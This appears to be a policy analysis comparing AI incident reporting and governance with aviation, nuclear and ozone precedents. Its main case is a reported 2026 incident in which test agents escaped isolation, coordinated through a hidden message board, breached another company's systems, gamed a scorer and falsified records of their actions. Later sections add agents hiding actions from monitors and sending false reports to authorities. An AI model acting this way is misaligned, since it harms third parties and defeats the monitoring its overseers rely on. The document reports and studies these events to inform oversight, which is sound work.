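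An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to be lenient. One proposal for auditing AI companies therefore calls for disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and a body to supervise the auditors. That body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after the accounting scandal at Enron. AI companies that give outside testers confidential access now usually do so under private contracts, and can influence what the testers examine and publish.

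### Confidential reports and independent investigators

In 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed combining mandatory, voluntary and public reporting of AI incidents. Some voluntary systems already exist. The AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020, relies mainly on news stories, so it misses errors that only insiders know about. In 2024 the research organization MITRE began collecting and sharing anonymized reports from companies.

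Many pilots use the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) because it can protect them from a fine or a suspended license. A similar system for AI could not offer engineers the same incentive, because they have no license to lose. They are more likely to fear their employer, so a regulator's promise not to punish them would help only if it also stopped the company from doing so.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman called in 2017 for a National Algorithms Safety Board, modeled partly on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). No such board exists for AI, but the US government tried something similar for hacking with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which began work in 2022 and published reports on major attacks. It belonged to the Department of Homeland Security, had company executives among its members and could not compel anyone to testify. The department dismissed its members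 in January 2025, while they were investigating the Chinese hacking of American telephone companies. Congress had separated the NTSB from the Department of Transportation 50 years earlier to make it independent.

### Reporting duties in law

Three laws now require or will soon require AI companies to report some incidents. The table covers the rules for the most capable models.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
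|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
| What companies must report | Death or injury from a stolen model or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception by models | Largely the same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights |
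| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national regulators |
| Protection for employees who speak up | Yes, for staff who handle the most serious risks | Only under general state labor law | Yes, under EU whistleblower law |

The European code's two-day limit applies to disruption of critical infrastructure. The limit is five days for serious security breaches, ten for deaths and fifteen for most other serious harm. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, but the EU has postponed most of those duties to December 2027 or August 2028.

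These laws differ from ASRS in three important ways. The company makes the report, not the person who noticed the problem, and it gets no waiver of penalties in return. In California it can owe up to $1 million for failing to report. The laws also mostly cover harm that has already happened. California's main provision for near-misses applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an AI agent broke out of a test and entered another company's computers without hurting anyone, the developer would generally have to report it only if the model had also deceived it in this way.

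Finally, the lessons may not reach other companies. NASA sends alerts about hazards as it finds them and publishes a monthly newsletter. California exempts its reports from public records requests, which should make companies more candid. But it only has to publish an anonymous summary once a year, beginning in 2027, so a competitor with the same fault might not hear about it for months.

Lee and Hedlin write in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents. Bills that would require this have stalled in Congress, and the White House accord of September 2026 sets no reporting deadlines.

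### An atomic agency for AI

In 2023 Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. The new agency would inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies use their systems.

This would give the new agency more power over safety than the IAEA has. IAEA inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, but the agency mostly advises on the safety of power plants. It was founded in 1957 after President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology, not in response to an accident. Countries that accepted inspections could expect technical help in return. Some AI proposals include a similar exchange. Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a plan by Cullen O'Keefe in which countries would regulate advanced AI at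 home, share its benefits and restrict supplies to countries that stayed out.

Critics doubt that inspectors could track trained AI models as they track uranium, because a model is not a physical material and anyone who steals one can copy it. Several researchers therefore propose monitoring the advanced chips that developers need to train models. Mauricio Baker argued in 2023 that this could make an AI treaty about as manageable to verify as past nuclear agreements, if governments prepared the methods early. However, chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and controlling them would not contain a model that has already leaked.

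Hiroshima showed governments what the bomb could do, but they still could not agree on how to control it. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Another objection, that governments disagree about the dangers of AI whereas Hiroshima had united them, therefore overstates how much they agreed after Hiroshima.

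No international body can inspect AI companies today. The United Nations created a scientific panel on AI in 2025, but it only assesses research.

### Limits on the Montreal model

Laws on AI already use numerical thresholds. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it, and California's threshold is 10^26. These thresholds determine which companies have extra duties, whereas the Montreal Protocol limited how much of a chemical a country could produce. In 2023, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed something closer to the Protocol, a worldwide cap on the computing power used in training, but no government has adopted such a cap.

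Like the Protocol, the European threshold is easy to revise. The European Commission can change it unless the European Parliament or the member governments object, usually within three months. In California, a state department will recommend updates, but the legislature has to pass them.

Computing power is a worse measure of danger than tons of CFCs. A ton of CFC-11 does roughly the same damage whoever makes it, while developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. At that rate, the time until a developer needs only a tenth as much is

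8 × log₂(10) = 27 months

so a model that once required 10^26 operations would fall to the European threshold in a little over two years. Governments would have to keep lowering a fixed threshold just to cover the same capabilities.

Governments had scheduled the Montreal Protocol talks before they learned of the ozone hole. The Protocol is therefore better evidence for starting negotiations early than for waiting for an alarming discovery, though people who cite it as proof that a shock can produce a treaty often credit the hole alone.

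### A channel between Washington and Beijing

The clearest and newest borrowing from the hotline is in a September 2026 agreement between the United States and China. The two countries agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits, according to the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

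The 1963 US-Soviet hotline agreement specified the cable route, the backup radio circuit and the equipment, but the public statements of 2026 about a US-China AI channel contain no comparable details. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model or a market crash, and who would staff each end. In mid-November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

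Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. That sounds closer to the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents than to the hotline, and it would share the convention's weakness, because the country responsible would decide whether to report an incident. The channel could still help in a crisis. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagines AI agents breaking into sensitive infrastructure in one country while the other struggles to show that it did not order an attack. President Johnson used the hotline for a similar purpose after the attack on the *Liberty* in 1967.

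Lee and Hedlin argue that American and Chinese companies do not yet give their governments the information they would need to share through the channel. They put the annual budget of the main US government office for testing AI at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides responsibility for AI among several agencies.

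Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed in November that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. Officials scheduled the next session of the AI dialogue for November 27, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from UDN. Bessent also hopes to exchange methods for testing models before release, which may be harder than sending warnings. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation, which Hatz summarizes, found that sharing complex safety technology takes a lot of trust because each side risks revealing sensitive information.

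### What the analogies are good for

Hatz found that researchers often draw on nuclear history without proposing to copy its institutions. Some borrow concepts, such as deterrence. Others look for mistakes to avoid. Toby Ord, for example, studied how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project and concluded that AI developers should not count on secrecy to give them time for last-minute safety work. Still others cite the Baruch Plan, which failed, to show that governments have seriously considered very ambitious ideas.

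The usual objections to comparing AI with nuclear technology are that AI is a general-purpose technology, that private companies lead its development, that it changes quickly and that software is hard to monitor. Hatz replies that the differences can be instructive too, because they can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair defense of the research, but it does not support proposals that depend on the two technologies being alike, as most plans for an "IAEA for AI" do.

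Hatz describes the works on domestic safety rules as quite optimistic that AI regulation can build on proven frameworks. These works draw on aviation, pharmaceuticals and finance as well as nuclear power. But her review included only works that drew on the nuclear domain and made recommendations for AI. It would have excluded a study that examined the comparison and found nothing to recommend, so it cannot show how often the comparison offers nothing useful for AI.

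## Whether a warning from AI would share these features

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the computers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI has called the break-in a "warning shot", and investigators have described it in more detail than most AI incidents, so it is a good case to compare with the earlier ones.

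### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, using 898 hacking problems from the ExploitGym test. It intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, and it had not applied all the safeguards that protect its public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says its models had never solved 198 of the problems, some of which may have no solution. Agents stuck on these problems looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to leave messages for one another, reached the internet and broke into outside systems. They obtained some private data from Hugging Face's systems, but none of these actions improved their scores.

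Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, carried out a separate inquiry. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). A few agents refused to take part and described the activity as unethical. The break-in did some harm but injured nobody, so by this report's definitions it was a limited disaster, though a very small one.

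The Hugging Face breach also had precursors. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff repaired the affected system, which happened to erase the messages. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the message board, so they let the tests resume, and by July 8 the agents had built a new one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs. Similarly, the people who recognized the danger before Three Mile Island could not act on it themselves.

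### The eight features

On the scale used for the eight historical cases, the break-in would rate "partly" on most features.

The *harm* was visible mainly because the companies disclosed it. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected. Some later incidents were more odd than harmful. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* says that a test model from Anthropic, a rival company, submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's website, and that the department processed none of them. Another Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

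*Attribution* was quick once OpenAI looked. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* recounts that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity on July 19. The company traced the attack to its own models the next day and said so publicly on July 21. But Hugging Face depended on OpenAI to check its own records and admit what it found. If criminals had been running a copied model on their own computers, no company would have had those records.

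Investigators know less about why the agents behaved as they did. OpenAI says looking up solutions online was a primary driver, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. OpenAI also found that cheating had become more common during a training run that helped produce the main model, and says this "may have contributed". The early dispute over Chernobyl was similar, in that people knew where the radioactive cloud had come from but not what had caused the explosion.

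Part of the fix already existed. OpenAI had software that checked its agents' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had improved the software with knowledge of this incident. OpenAI also found that running the models with the instructions and software that ChatGPT users get could make them over a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. These measures discourage or catch bad behavior without removing its cause. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

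The *cost* of reform is high if it includes slower development. OpenAI reports "significant cost and delays to frontier research" from its response. Monitoring and isolation are cheaper, and a company can add them without giving up its next model.

The United States has institutions that can respond, including the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, but it has no equivalent of the National Transportation Safety Board for AI. METR and Redwood investigated by invitation and without payment, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, could remove non-public information from their report, and agreed to a list of questions that excluded how training had produced the behavior. The investigators could not run the main model themselves. They say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.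 A crash investigator would not accept such terms from an aircraft manufacturer. METR had asked for broader access, including the right to run the models and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

*Industry interest* is mixed. Several AI executives have asked for government intervention. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. DuPont faced a similar suspicion over CFCs. A company can want a rule for selfish reasons and still be right that it would reduce harm.

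Whether there are *few actors* depends on the reform. One government could impose a reporting rule on the handful of leading American developers. A worldwide limit would need at least China's consent. OpenAI also expects many other models, including ones anyone can download, to reach comparable abilities soon.

The *flow of data* is unusually rich but hard to trust. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. About 7% contained small tests in which agents had falsified the record of their own actions to try to fool the scorer. The researchers could not read so much text unaided, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They did not notice it lying but could not rule that out. Investigators in the eight earlier cases sometimes faced evasive witnesses, but they never had to rely on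 a recording device that might have altered its own record.

### The response so far

OpenAI acted first, and by late August it had paused some training of its latest models and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also began to require monitoring of all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitors raise a severe alarm, staff should now stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

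These changes did not prevent another escape. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. It resumed training on October 1, after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

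Outsiders have confirmed only part of this work. On October 22, METR and Redwood reported flaws from an earlier review of OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) notes that the two organizations had not verified this. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to host embedded evaluators, whose value will depend on what the companies let them see.

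The main federal measure is the White House accord of September 29. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to control how their models behave, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor and have an independent board committee review the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page. It has no formal enforcement mechanism and does not appear to cover the rest of the industry, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

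On December 3, the six companies agreed with officials to form the internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The accord therefore meets the test of adoption, but nobody can yet say whether the companies have carried it out.

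It is less clear whether companies must report incidents. In October, after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving government websites, the president's new AI task force said that reporting them was a national security duty, not a voluntary step. It did not say how it would check compliance or punish a company that failed to report. About a week later, the head of the task force, Jay Clayton, still described mandatory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027.

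California's reporting law may not cover a case like this, because its main provision for near-misses applies only if a model deceived its developer. Agents falsified records during the July tests, but it is unclear whether trying to fool an automated scorer counts as deceiving the developer.

Other authorities are using their existing powers. The FTC has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and a group of state attorneys general has sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the Senate on September 30. These inquiries may uncover useful facts, but they are not themselves reforms.

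It is too early to know whether harm has fallen or whether the changes will last. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents since July. That number partly reflects a wider search through old records, so we can't tell from it whether the agents are behaving better or worse. The number of mistakes pilots report has the same limitation.

### The case that AI is different

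The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people, argues that AI developers cannot learn from failures as other engineers do. *Will there be warning shots?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by MIRI's leaders, uses the example of Apollo 1. In 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed its three astronauts. Engineers traced the fire to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaky cooling line, and found that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made it worse. Six of the next seven Apollo spacecraft sent to land on the Moon succeeded. MIRI says that AI developers, by contrast, retrain a misbehaving model until the behavior becomes rare, without finding out what inside the model produced it. They can do little else, because a model's abilities come from training rather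 than part-by-part design.

The July break-in supports much of MIRI's argument. OpenAI identified patterns in its agents' behavior, such as persisting with impossible tasks, but could not point to the equivalent of a damaged wire. Part of its remedy is more training, which rewards models for stopping when a task seems impossible. But the company did understand and repair flaws in the system meant to contain the agents. The argument therefore applies much better to the models than to the precautions around them.

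People also disagree about what the incident showed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected to calling the models "rogue", arguing that such language confuses autonomy with "faulty reward functions" in a system doing a task its developers had assigned (Common Dreams). A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Institute agreed that nobody had acted maliciously but found this more alarming, since it meant an AI could do harm without anyone misusing it.

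These critics mostly agree about what the agents did. But Khlaaf's view implies that companies mainly need better tests and stronger isolation, while people who see a deeper failure of control want much stricter limits on the models themselves. MIRI adds that companies could interpret almost any accident as a reason to build more AI. After an attack with an AI-designed virus, for example, they might say that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

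Competition discourages restraint. American officials have argued that slowing down would give China an advantage, and a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot had impressed investors days before OpenAI's disclosure. The United States and the Soviet Union did agree to limit nuclear testing in 1963, but they could keep developing weapons by testing underground. A limit on training the most capable AI models would leave no similar way to continue the work each side values most.

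Finally, a company that publishes a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies the way Johnson & Johnson recalled 31 million bottles of Tylenol. OpenAI was able to quarantine the model behind most of the July attack because the company had never released it. A developer that made the same mistake with a published model would have far fewer options.

### The case that AI is similar

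Some of these objections set a standard that the earlier reforms did not meet. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. Anesthesiologists adopted monitoring standards without proof of how many lives they would save. Both reforms addressed a known route to harm, and AI companies could do the same by isolating their agents and watching them closely, even if nobody can explain a particular model's behavior. The comparison is limited because AI agents, unlike CFCs, can adapt to the controls on them. The agents in July looked for ways to falsify their records.

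The leading developers also suffer for one another's failures, as nuclear utilities did after 1979. The FTC's inquiry covers OpenAI and Anthropic, and the agency reportedly plans to send demands to other AI companies. Nvidia and Meta had no part in the July break-in, but they signed the accord that followed. This pressure is weaker than it was in nuclear power, where owners feared that another accident could close every plant. An AI company might instead win customers from a competitor that has just had an accident.

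Alarm about AI has spread without mass harm. When others praised OpenAI for disclosing the break-in, David Krueger, who runs the campaign group Evitable, replied that he would save his praise until the company stopped endangering his life, according to Common Dreams. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked what more evidence anyone needed short of a significant real-world incident. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports growing public concern about the risks of the most advanced AI models. The accident at Three Mile Island transformed the nuclear industry's rules without causing any detectable deaths, but it left a ruined reactor and frightened families who had fled their homes. The break-in left nothing comparable for people to see.

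Incident records may be the best reason for optimism. METR's report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping their test environments. Four companies gave METR access to internal models and unpublished information. Nuclear engineers likewise count precursors to learn about serious accidents before they happen. But AI companies share this information voluntarily and could stop when it becomes embarrassing.

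### Learning requires survival

People can learn from an accident only if they survive it with enough time and power to respond. MIRI argues that a superintelligence hostile to human interests would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could stop, so any warning would have to come from a weaker system. People might then fix that system's faults and conclude they had solved the problem.

The risk grows with the number of accidents needed. If each serious accident has probability c of being unrecoverable, and the accidents are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is

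(1 − c)^n

Suppose that c is 10% and an industry needs five accidents to learn how to prevent them. The chance of surviving all five is 0.9^5, or 59%. No airline crash could have ended civilization, so aviation could learn from hundreds of them. Nobody knows the value of c for AI. It is close to zero for incidents like the one in July, but MIRI worries that it could rise sharply, with little warning, as systems become more capable.

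Of the eight cases, only the Cuban missile crisis clearly risked a disaster, full nuclear war, that could have destroyed the governments that needed to learn from it. They learned from a near-miss instead, but imperfectly, because American officials did not know how close the submarine B-59 had come to using its nuclear torpedo. Ozone loss was a slower version of the same problem. People could have survived the early damage, but CFCs last so long in the atmosphere that waiting for widespread illness would have committed the world to decades of further harm, so governments had to act largely on forecasts. The other six hazards could kill many people, but even their worst accidents would have left someone able to investigate and change the rules.
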